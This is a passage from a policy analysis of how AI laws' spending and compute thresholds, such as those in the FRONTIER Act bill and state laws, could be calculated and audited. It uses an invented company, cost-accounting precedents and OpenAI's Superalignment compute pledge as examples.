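Auditors already examine a listed group's accounts and give an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. They set the threshold for this across the whole group, often starting from about 5% of pre-tax profit. Five per cent of Alphabet's $129.0bn operating profit for 2025 is about $6.5bn, more than six times the bill's lower spending limit. Auditors test individual items to a finer tolerance and also consider the kind of error, but they have no reason to check AI development spending to within a few hundred million dollars.

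The accounts don't contain that figure. Auditors would object if a company moved a large sum from cost of revenue to research expense, but how it divides research expense between advertising models and general models changes neither total.

A company could instead hire an accountant to examine only the threshold calculation. Whether an error is material would then depend on how far the reported figure is from the limit. It would take an error of $195m to change the result for a group that reports $1,194m, but only $11m for one that reports $1,010m. The accountant could test the calculation thoroughly and give a positive conclusion, or do less work and state only that nothing appeared wrong. A regulator could also specify the checks, such as matching 500 jobs to their scripts, and draw its own conclusion from the results.

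An accountant can give a conclusion only if the criteria are precise enough that another competent accountant would reach a similar result. The bill's word "attributable" isn't that precise, and the July text doesn't direct the Under Secretary to define it. An accountant could confirm that a company followed its own written method, but not that the method produces the correct figure under the law.

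### Audits under the FRONTIER Act bill and Illinois law

Under the bill's July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own published safety framework. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the internal controls for putting the framework into practice. The framework covers matters such as risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident response, but not the developer's spending. The auditor may see the records reasonably necessary for this work, so it has little basis for demanding a cluster's invoices.

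The licensed organisations that assess very large developers have the wider task of judging whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are adequate. They must report at least every six months. But their task doesn't include checking the threshold calculation either.

Adding the calculation to the annual audit would help only a little. A developer that calculates its spending at $990m doesn't count itself as a large frontier developer, so it hires no auditor. An audit that included the calculation could catch a company that belonged in the top tier but had placed itself in the middle one. To catch companies that wrongly placed themselves in the lowest tier, the law would have to require a calculation from every frontier developer, or at least from those that had spent more than, say, half the limit.

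Without such a rule, enforcement depends on someone suspecting an error. The US Attorney General could then sue for up to $1m a day because the developer had no published framework, and for another $10,000 a day because it had not registered. The bill excuses an inaccurate statement in a report on a new model if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for a mistaken threshold calculation, but the $1m is a maximum and a court could take good faith into account. A developer near the threshold therefore has reason to keep its evidence even if nobody audits it.

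Illinois's audit duty may be wider. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an annual audit of developers' compliance by an independent third party. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the law sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. If "compliance" means compliance with the whole Act, an auditor could check whether the developer had correctly identified its frontier models, and therefore check its count of training operations. The audit would not cover that count if "compliance" means only compliance with the safety framework, as in the federal bill.

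Audits in Illinois are unlikely to involve cost allocation. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the state's Act is substantially modelled on the California and New York laws, which measure a company's size by its revenue. If Illinois does the same, an auditor would at most need to check the whole corporate group's revenue and the number of operations used to train each model. The Act takes effect in January 2027 and audits begin a year later, so there are no audits yet from which to tell how auditors will interpret their task.

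### Itemised reports

The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose is designed for this kind of checking, because someone else has to be able to audit it. They compare it to the reports that companies already file with financial regulators, which help officials to find problems and also make companies more careful. For the invented group, the main part of such a report might look like this:

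| Use of the cluster | Hours a year | Share of amounts paid over 36 months | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 65m | $575m | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning, including generated answers | 25m | $221m | Counted |
| Experiments | 45m | $398m | Counted |
| Training advertising models | 60m | $531m | Excluded, on a narrow reading of "artificial intelligence" |
| Running advertising models | 120m | $1,062m | Excluded as inference |
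| Inference with general models | 75m | $663m | Excluded as inference |
| Total | 390m | $3,450m | $1,194m counted |

The excluded rows are the most useful part of the table because they show a regulator what the group left out of the $1,194m total. A regulator who thinks advertising models count can add $531m without asking for anything else. The rows must also add up to what the group paid, so any cost the group removes from one row must appear in another.

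Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, just as accountants estimate the fair value of some assets. They suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish acceptable methods, error margins and templates. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model could report the exact cost from its invoice and estimate the number of operations from the market price of computing.

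Some exemptions would be difficult to audit. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if they can show that it didn't also make the model more capable. An accountant can confirm what it cost to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but finding out whether that training also made the model better at other tasks requires testing the model before and after. This exemption also wouldn't fit the FRONTIER Act bill, because the bill expressly counts spending on security and evaluation.

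Casper and colleagues would also exempt models and data that a developer downloads for free, which requires simpler evidence to check. They suggest still counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months, because otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and then leave its cost out. The auditor therefore needs to know who released the material and when.

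They offer principles for a future standard and expect grey areas to remain, such as basic research that later turns out to help a model. An itemised report would at least list the cost of that research separately, so a regulator could see how much it affects the total.

### Cost and trade secrets

Developers can object that such a report would be expensive. The invoices are easy to collect, but engineers would have to spend time reconstructing what old jobs did. Reconstructing only a sample of those jobs would be much cheaper. *Subpart 31.2* of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation already lets government contractors use statistical sampling to account for costs that the government won't pay.

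An auditor of the invented group could estimate how much development is hidden among the 255m busy hours a year with other labels by picking 400 of those accelerator-hours at random and investigating the job behind each one. If 8 of them, or 2%, turn out to be development, the best estimate is that the group mislabelled about 5m hours a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2m to 10m. At the group's cost per hour, that would add between $20m and $90m to the 36-month total.

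This calculation assumes the 400 hours are independent, which they aren't if many come from the same very large job. The auditor should therefore examine the largest jobs individually and sample only the rest. Sampling measures how often the group failed to apply its own definition of development, but it can't settle whether a type of job counts as development.

A more serious objection is that a competitor could learn a lot from the itemised table, including how many chips a laboratory has and how it divides them between experiments and large training runs. The July text of the bill already addresses this problem for safety audits. A developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. It may also redact the published report to protect trade secrets, if it explains the redactions and keeps the redacted information for at least five years. The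 section on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, although the section on audits mentions only the redacted one.

A compute report could work the same way. The regulator would get the whole table, and the public would get the method and the conclusion. Outsiders would have to trust an auditor whom the developer chose and paid. The bill reduces this problem for its safety audits by forbidding both financial interests between the auditor and the developer and any payment that depends on the result. Limits on copying would hinder a compute audit more than a review of safety policies, because nobody can check millions of job records by reading them on site. The auditor would need to run its own tests on the developer's systems.

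### A precedent from government contracts

The US government has long had to check how contractors divide shared costs. Under many defence contracts, it pays what the work costs plus a fee, so what it pays depends on how much of the cost of a shared factory or head office the contractor charges to each contract. The Cost Accounting Standards (CAS) govern this for larger contracts. Standard 418 covers how to distinguish direct from indirect costs and how to divide cost pools, and Standard 403 covers head-office costs.

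*CAS 418*, as reproduced by GovCWiki, requires a business unit to have a written policy for classifying costs as direct or indirect and to apply it consistently. Without consistency, the invented group could count depreciation at first, then switch to counting payments once the chip purchase had dropped out of the 36-month window. It would then never reach $1bn, even though there are arguments for each method.

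Standard 418 also requires homogeneous cost pools, meaning roughly that all the costs in a pool should relate to their users in the same way. A pool that mixes old and new chips would fail this test if some teams used only the new ones, because the old chips' costs are unrelated to those teams.

Finally, the contractor must divide each pool in reasonable proportion to the benefit each user receives or the costs each user causes. For most pools, the preferred measure under the standard is the resources each user consumed. If that isn't practical, the contractor can use a measure of output, and if that isn't practical either, a substitute that varies with the services received. For a cluster, accelerator-hours measure consumption and generated tokens measure output. A company with a usable job log would therefore have difficulty justifying an allocation based on headcount.

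Standard 403 has a similar order of preference for head-office costs. The company assigns costs directly to its businesses where it can, and groups most of the others into pools that it divides by a causal measure. It divides the remaining costs, such as that of the chief executive's office, by a general measure of each business's size. One formula in the standard averages a business's shares of payroll, revenue and tangible assets. If the invented AI unit has 10% of payroll, 5% of revenue and half of the assets, the formula gives it 22% of the cost, although it accounts for 54% of the cluster's busy hours. The cost of a cluster with a log shouldn't be divided by this general measure, even if the head office owns the cluster.

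The Defense Contract Audit Agency checks contractors' costs for the government, and its *Chapter 8 Cost Accounting Standards* (2021) provides guidance and worked examples for individual standards. AI developers and their auditors have nothing comparable for compute. Examples of how to treat a failed run or a shared experiment would probably improve consistency more than a longer definition of "attributable".

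Under *Subpart 31.2*, when a contracting officer decides in writing that the government won't pay for a certain cost, the contractor must identify other costs incurred for the same purpose in similar circumstances. An equivalent rule could also be useful here, because one decision about the answers generated in reinforcement learning would apply to all similar jobs, and the regulator wouldn't have to raise the matter again each year.

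Other parts of the system would transfer less well. Auditors of government contracts look for costs that don't belong, because contractors usually gain by charging more to the contract. A developer near a spending limit gains by attributing less to AI development, so its auditors would have to look for missing costs. A contract is also easier to identify than "AI development", because it has a number that employees can charge their time to from the first day. Finally, contractors agree to audits when they accept government money, while a developer that sells nothing to the government would have to open its records only if a law required it.

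The standards are also unpopular with some practitioners. A National Law Review column on contract costs describes the allocation rules as "burdensome" and far more detailed than the government's general cost principles. Even so, the standards let contractors choose among reasonable methods, so a developer could start with the method that gives the lowest result and apply it consistently for years.

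### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A promise to dedicate a share of compute has all the problems of a threshold calculation, and it also needs a clear denominator. In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for this problem.

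"Secured to date" seems to limit the pledge to the computing OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including capacity it had ordered but not yet received. But one of Kahn's sources told him that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

These readings can give very different results. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing in the first year and doubles its capacity every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years.

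| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all computing each year | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the initial capacity each year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the initial capacity each year | 20 | 1.3% |

The highest figure is fifteen times the lowest, and people have described the pledge in terms that fit the highest. In *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), from Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked OpenAI about dedicating 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research, and what the actual percentage was if it wasn't doing so. They didn't mention that the pledge was limited to computing already secured. OpenAI's reply referred to the computing it "had secured", but BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) again described the promise as 20% of the company's computing resources. OpenAI told the senators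 it was keeping the commitment but didn't say how much computing it had allocated so far.

In its reply, OpenAI also wrote that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not one team. The announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing for "superintelligence alignment", which is narrower than AI safety. For example, testing a current chatbot for harmful answers is safety work, but it's doubtful that the original pledge covers it.

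About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the computing secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month and didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike's statement fits their account.

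This is good evidence that the team had much less computing than most readers of the announcement would have expected. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the sources didn't measure alignment work elsewhere in the company and the four years don't end until July 2027. On the most lenient reading, OpenAI could still provide nearly all of the promised computing in the final year.

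An auditor could check a more exact promise. For example, OpenAI could have promised to give alignment research at least 20% of the accelerator-hours available in each of the next four years on the chips it had on 5 July 2023, and to publish a list of the projects that counted. The auditor would need an inventory of the chips on that date, a usage log for each year and evidence of what the jobs were for. The evidence of purpose would still be the least reliable, though here the company would be tempted to count too many jobs as alignment research.

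### Comparing the range with the distance to the limit

An allocation needs closer checking when its result is near the limit. A company can calculate its figure by every method it could reasonably defend under the rule. The choice of method affects whether the company is over the limit only if some results fall above it and others below.

A regulator could place Alphabet in the bill's top tier without seeing its cluster logs, because even a low estimate from its published accounts puts its AI spending above $10bn.

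The invented group is harder to judge. Headcount, revenue and running cost aren't defensible ways to measure what it spent on AI development, and the other methods give figures from $693m to $1,215m, on either side of the $1bn limit. But the bill's wording favours amounts paid, and the lowest figure on that basis is $1,063m, which is above the limit even before salaries are added. That figure would fall below $1bn if slightly more than 8m of the 135m hours a year counted as development were really something else, so the classification of those hours is worth checking.

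If an agency read the law as counting only depreciation, salaries could bring the total close to $1bn, and the treatment of idle time, which made no difference under the earlier reading, could decide the result. The auditor would then need to find out why the chips were idle.

A company shouldn't settle such a case by averaging the two figures. The average of $779m and $1,194m is about $987m, which is under the limit, but no reading of the bill produces that figure. Averaging makes sense when two methods imperfectly measure the same quantity, as the hardware and architecture estimates of a model's training operations do. Depreciation and payments are different quantities, so the law has to specify which one to use.

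Regulators could also use the range to decide which developers to audit closely. The group's highest defensible figure is about 1.75 times its lowest. If methods differ by a similar factor at other companies, a developer with a single rough estimate above $1.75bn is over the $1bn limit under every method, and one with an estimate below about $570m is under it. Only developers in between would need a full itemised report. Hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of training operations typically differ by a factor of 1.4, so an estimate between about 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 leaves it unclear whether a model is over the 10^26 threshold. That range is wider if the parties also disagree about which jobs count.

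Companies whose compute total could fall on either side of the limit have a reason to prefer low figures, since staying under it lets them avoid an audit and other duties. They can lower the total without falsifying anything, because several reasonable choices that each reduce it slightly can have a large combined effect. If a company has to report the full range of totals that reasonable choices would give, the regulator can see when it has taken the lowest option every time.

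The regulator can also compare the result with figures the company prepared for other purposes. For example, a company that claims the US research tax credit benefits from classifying more of its computing as research. The tax definition of research differs from the bill's definition of development, so the two totals needn't match, but the company should be able to explain a large gap.

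## Whether spending is a better trigger than training compute

If a law counted only training operations or total revenue, no one would need to price a shared cluster to apply it. Lawmakers who choose spending have to deal with all the questions of how to account for shared costs, so they need a reason to think spending identifies the right companies.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. They compare AI with banking and medicines. American law regulates many financial institutions according to their size, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

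### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the premise that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These models also do better with more time to reason, so their abilities depend partly on compute used after training. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and a limit on each model would not cover the combination.

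Their second premise is that the definition of training compute will become harder to administer. They raise the cases of synthetic data, failed runs, and automated research. In the last case, a model above the limit might discover a better architecture, which its developer then uses to train a second model below the limit. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model inherits the first one's legal status, whether it matters that people did some of the work, and what happens if the second model discovers another architecture. If states answered differently, the law could cover a model in one state but not in another.

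The third premise is that risk arises from a developer's activities as a whole. Some of that risk comes from how the company operates rather than from the properties of a model. For example, it might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other has dangerous biological knowledge.

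Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover developers that spend a great deal on AI research. They expect the companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models, so legislators would need to revise a spending threshold less often. A high threshold would also spare start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, makes the same point about start-ups in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. He praises the bill for tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments".

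The sample statute in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper covers anyone who spent more than $1bn on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The term means work intended to develop or train advanced models on extensive, diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim that they can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. This definition excludes models that only rank advertisements, while the FRONTIER Act bill seems to include them. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an example. A legislature could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

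A single calendar year is a poor period for measuring the spending of a company that buys its own chips. Suppose the invented group buys its cluster in January. If the law counts payments, the group spends $1,090m on developing general models that year and $52m the next. The law would cover the group in the first year because of its planned spending and in the second because of its past spending, but not in the third. If the law counts yearly write-offs instead, development costs $260m a year and the law never covers the group.

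### How well compute and spending track capability

The first premise partly depends on a narrow definition of "training compute." Ball and Ramakrishnan use the term only for computing done before reinforcement learning and other late stages of training. California's law and the European Commission's guidelines also count reinforcement learning, so compute used in the newer training methods that began with o1 still counts toward a model's legal total.

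Other parts of the premise are better supported. No current limit counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, and better methods keep reducing the operations needed for a given level of ability. In the 2026 critique *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado adds that developers can derive small models from large ones at a fraction of the cost, for instance by distillation or pruning parts of the network. As a result, models with identical capabilities may face different rules.

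A compute limit can also come to cover too many models. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 was the first model to exceed 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will be above that limit by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) describes a similar problem with American export controls on supercomputers. The controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, but ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government had to revise the figure repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete.

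Spending limits also become outdated. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use cost about $1bn a month in early 2026, while Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a limit of $1bn a year. Any sensible limit would cover Anthropic, but companies well behind the frontier may also pass $1bn a year as budgets grow.

Spending, like training compute, is an indirect measure of capability. The Institute for Law & AI describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and warns that rules built on layers of proxies can drift from their purpose. Spending is at least as far removed from risk, because the money goes to chips, data and researchers, which may or may not produce a capable model.

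A spending trigger includes research that a per-model compute count leaves out, whether or not that research leads to a better model. Epoch AI estimates that less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. This broader coverage seems the best reason to prefer a spending trigger in a law meant to find the companies most likely to make the next advance.

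Some critics would rather measure capability directly. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act already defines frontier models by capability rather than by a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

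A capability test would remove the need for allocation, but developers generally can't measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties, since finding one would bring them under the law. They think the public will have to rely on developers' own investigations for some time, so this is a serious drawback.

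### Which measure is easier to define

A spending test removes some of the hard questions in the second premise. If a company uses one model to find an architecture for another, the research counts when the company pays for it, whichever model benefits. There is also no need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

But the company must then decide what its chips cost in a given period, how to assign the cost of idle hours and which kinds of AI count. For the invented group, defensible spending figures differ by a factor of about 1.75, while the two main methods of counting operations typically give results that differ by a factor of 1.4. One invented group can't show that spending is generally less precise, but any company that owns shared chips would face the same sources of variation. States could also adopt different accounting rules as easily as different definitions of training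 compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say little about how to measure spending. They consider the objection that a developer could split its research costs among several companies to keep each one under the limit, and reply that the law already has remedies. For example, courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, and banking regulators have tests for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect bad-faith evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

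That is plausible for shell companies, but most of the difficulty with a shared cluster doesn't involve bad faith. Two honest accountants could put the hypothetical group on opposite sides of $1bn if one counted payments and the other counted write-offs, and neither figure would look suspicious.

Ball's (2025) draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, is more specific. Its limit is $1bn over 36 months, including affiliates, so a company that spends steadily would reach it at a third of the yearly rate in the earlier sample. The draft counts expenditures that American accounting rules recognise and that are "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. It excludes general corporate overhead that isn't primarily for that work.

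The word "predominantly" works well for a researcher's salary but badly for a shared cluster. The invented group uses 35% of its busy hours to develop general models. If buying the cluster is a single expenditure, it isn't predominantly for frontier research, and none of the $3.0bn counts. If each job's share of the depreciation is a separate expenditure, the 35% counts. Under the first reading, a group could keep its entire hardware bill out of the total by mixing enough other work into every cluster.

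Ball's deadline gives a newly covered developer 120 days from the date when its audited financial statements first recognise that it has reached the limit. Financial statements don't normally contain a figure for frontier AI research, so a developer could argue that the 120 days never begin.

His definition of control is clearer than the FRONTIER Act bill's, because owning 25% of the voting interests is enough. A cloud company with 30% of a laboratory's voting shares would therefore be its affiliate, so selling the laboratory cheap computing would do less to keep it under the limit.

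### Risks that don't come from a model

The third premise is a good argument for giving companies duties that extend beyond their models, but a weaker one for using spending as the trigger, because a law can identify a company by one large model and then regulate everything the company does. The FRONTIER Act bill takes roughly this approach. It starts from a large model but also requires a large developer's safety framework to cover internal governance.

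Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss such combinations and accept that these would bring many of the same benefits. They call a statute that starts from a model but regulates the whole company a possible "intermediate step". But they object that the trigger would still have the weaknesses of training compute.

The choice of trigger then matters mainly for a company that does a lot of advanced research without training any model above the compute limit. Such a company could hold an algorithm worth stealing, and only a spending test would cover it. Such companies may be rare among the leading developers, since Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed today's compute limits.

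They also concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to models far behind the frontier, developers that spend too little to reach any spending threshold could pose serious risks. They have no full answer, but argue that the companies at the frontier would still need separate rules, and that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

### The advantages of compute and revenue

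Casper and colleagues quote Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute in regulation. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, it is quantifiable, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Casper and colleagues apply the same reasons to development costs, but costs are harder to measure early and harder for outsiders to verify when a company owns a shared cluster.

A developer can estimate how many operations training will take from the planned number of parameters and tokens, so it knows in advance whether the law will cover the model. The spending test in the FRONTIER Act bill counts only the previous 36 months, so a new laboratory could finish a powerful model before its spending reached $1bn. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample avoids this by including planned spending, but a regulator would then need to see the company's budget and judge whether it was realistic.

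Outsiders can verify the number of training operations more easily than spending because operations depend on physical quantities. An outsider who knows how many chips trained a model and for how long can estimate the operations to within a small factor, without knowing who owned the chips or what they cost. To estimate the spending, the outsider would need the company's accounts and its rule for allocating shared costs. A shared cluster makes both estimates harder because the outsider has to find out which chips trained the model.

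Toner and Fist, who ran an early series of workshops on how to define frontier AI, also found compute relatively easy to define, measure and verify. But they warned that strict duties would encourage creative accounting. American banks have to report transactions above $10,000, and many people respond by splitting large payments into smaller ones. A developer might divide its training in a similar way.

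California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires a review of the law's definitions. The California Department of Technology's recommendations must consider how complex it is to determine who is covered and whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer. A test based on AI spending would do badly on both points for a group like the hypothetical one.

Total revenue would work best, because listed companies publish it and auditors check it. Maldonado reports that Illinois's law matches California's, so all three state laws use revenue to identify large developers. Revenue also gives some idea whether a company can afford an audit.

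Revenue gives almost no indication of risk, however. Some laboratories have no sales, and a developer with sales may use its best models internally for months before customers see them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy group's August 2026 blueprint for federal law, cites evidence that models can reach dangerous capability thresholds while they are still only in internal use. A revenue test could therefore take effect after the most important period. Revenue can only narrow a group of companies that another test has already selected, because a supermarket chain can also earn more than $500m a year.

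### Requiring one test or all of them

Lawmakers can combine tests so that a developer is covered if it exceeds any one limit (an "either" rule) or only if it exceeds every limit (an "all" rule). Toner and Fist describe a similar choice between a narrow definition with extra criteria that bring more models in and a broad definition with ways for companies to show they should be exempt.

California's SB 1047 gained a spending test as it went through the legislature. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test was meant to catch efficient models in later years. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the second test with a requirement that the compute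 also cost more than $100m. At first the requirement would have made no difference, because 10^26 operations already cost more than $100m. As computing became cheaper, the May version would have covered more models, while the final version would have covered fewer.

The proposed FRONTIER Act uses compute alone for its lowest tier, while a developer must meet every limit to fall into either of the two tiers above it. The next table applies the limits for the "large" tier (10^26 operations, plus $1bn of AI development spending and $50m of revenue over 36 months) to five invented developers.

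| Developer | Compute alone | Spending alone | Either compute or spending | All three, as in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory: 10^27 operations, $20bn spent, $10bn revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory without sales: 3 × 10^26 operations, $5bn spent, no revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Efficient laboratory: 8 × 10^25 operations, $2bn spent, $500m revenue | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
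| Rich group with one cheap model: 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $300m spent, $24bn revenue | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Advertising company without general models: $3bn spent on ranking models, $100bn revenue | Not covered | Covered if all AI counts | Covered if all AI counts | Not covered |

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about efficient laboratories, but the bill excludes them even from its lowest tier. Both upper tiers cover only companies that already count as frontier developers under the compute test, so the spending test can only remove companies from that group, not add ones the compute test missed.

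The advertising company shows why an "either" rule needs a narrow definition of spending. If spending alone could trigger the rule, the bill's broad term "artificial intelligence" would cover every business that spent $1bn on any kind of machine learning. Ball's definition of frontier research would avoid this, but the company would have to separate its general models from the rest.

### What happens when the allocation is wrong

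An error that makes one figure too low is enough to remove a company from an "all" rule, but an "either" rule still covers the company if another figure is above its limit. An error that makes one figure too high can wrongly bring a company under an "either" rule but not under an "all" rule.

Suppose a law has two tests, and each independently has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer. A company that truly exceeds both limits has a 19% chance of escaping an "all" rule and a 1% chance of escaping an "either" rule. A company that is truly under both limits has a 1% chance of being wrongly covered by an "all" rule and a 19% chance of being wrongly covered by an "either" rule.

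If the invented group logged the machines that generate answers for reinforcement learning as inference, the general model's total would fall from 1.13 × 10^26 operations to about 8.9 × 10^25, under the compute limit. Its development spending, measured by payments, would stay above $1bn. A rule triggered by either compute or spending would still cover the group. Under the bill, the group would no longer be a frontier developer, regardless of its spending.

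If the group mislabels all of its reinforcement learning, both figures fall below their limits, so an "either" rule also fails. The two tests aren't independent, because both rely on the same job labels. Using both helps most when an error affects only one of them. For example, a wrong utilisation figure changes the operations but not the payments.

Casper and colleagues recommend separate limits for cost and compute, with either one triggering the duties. They point out that developers can trade one against the other, for example by using model-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of computing, instead of human-written data, which is expensive but takes none. If only one limit applied, a project could use this trade to stay below it, but under the either-one rule it would have to keep both cost and compute low.

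They also see each measure as a safeguard against error or fraud in the other. An "either" rule is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can rely on whichever figure has better evidence. Under an "all" rule, the regulator has to establish every figure, and the developer can contest the weakest one.

ARI nevertheless proposes that developers be covered only if they meet both a compute threshold and a spending threshold. They must have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations, and have spent at least $100m in the past year on "aggregate training of AI models". ARI wants to limit the law to a handful of well-funded companies. It calls compute an imperfect proxy and would have the regulator review the compute threshold at regular intervals.

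Replacing revenue with spending means ARI's rule would cover the laboratory without sales. But because the rule counts spending over one year, the result depends heavily on accounting. In the year after the invented group buys its chips, it pays only $150m to run them. Its training spending, including on the advertising models, is $58m if the law counts payments and $288m if it counts depreciation and running costs, so the group is covered only under the second method.

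The burden on a wrongly covered company depends on what the law requires of it. A report on a new model is a small burden, so an "either" rule seems reasonable for the lightest duties. Independent assessment is expensive, and qualified assessors may be scarce. The commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act's system will only work if enough organisations can carry out assessments without long delays. An "either" rule for the top tier could make such a shortage worse.

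The same commentary cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the bill. This is little evidence of what OpenAI thinks about spending as a trigger, because its development spending is so far above both limits that the choice hardly affects it.

The bill could cover the efficient laboratory if its lowest tier included any developer that exceeded either 10^26 operations or a limit on frontier research spending. A lower compute limit could also cover it. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends letting the Under Secretary lower the limit, but under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives the official can only raise it. Yet under the same text, the official must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the limits. Those advances reduce the number of operations a dangerous model needs, so raising the limit would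 leave out more of the models the bill is meant to cover.
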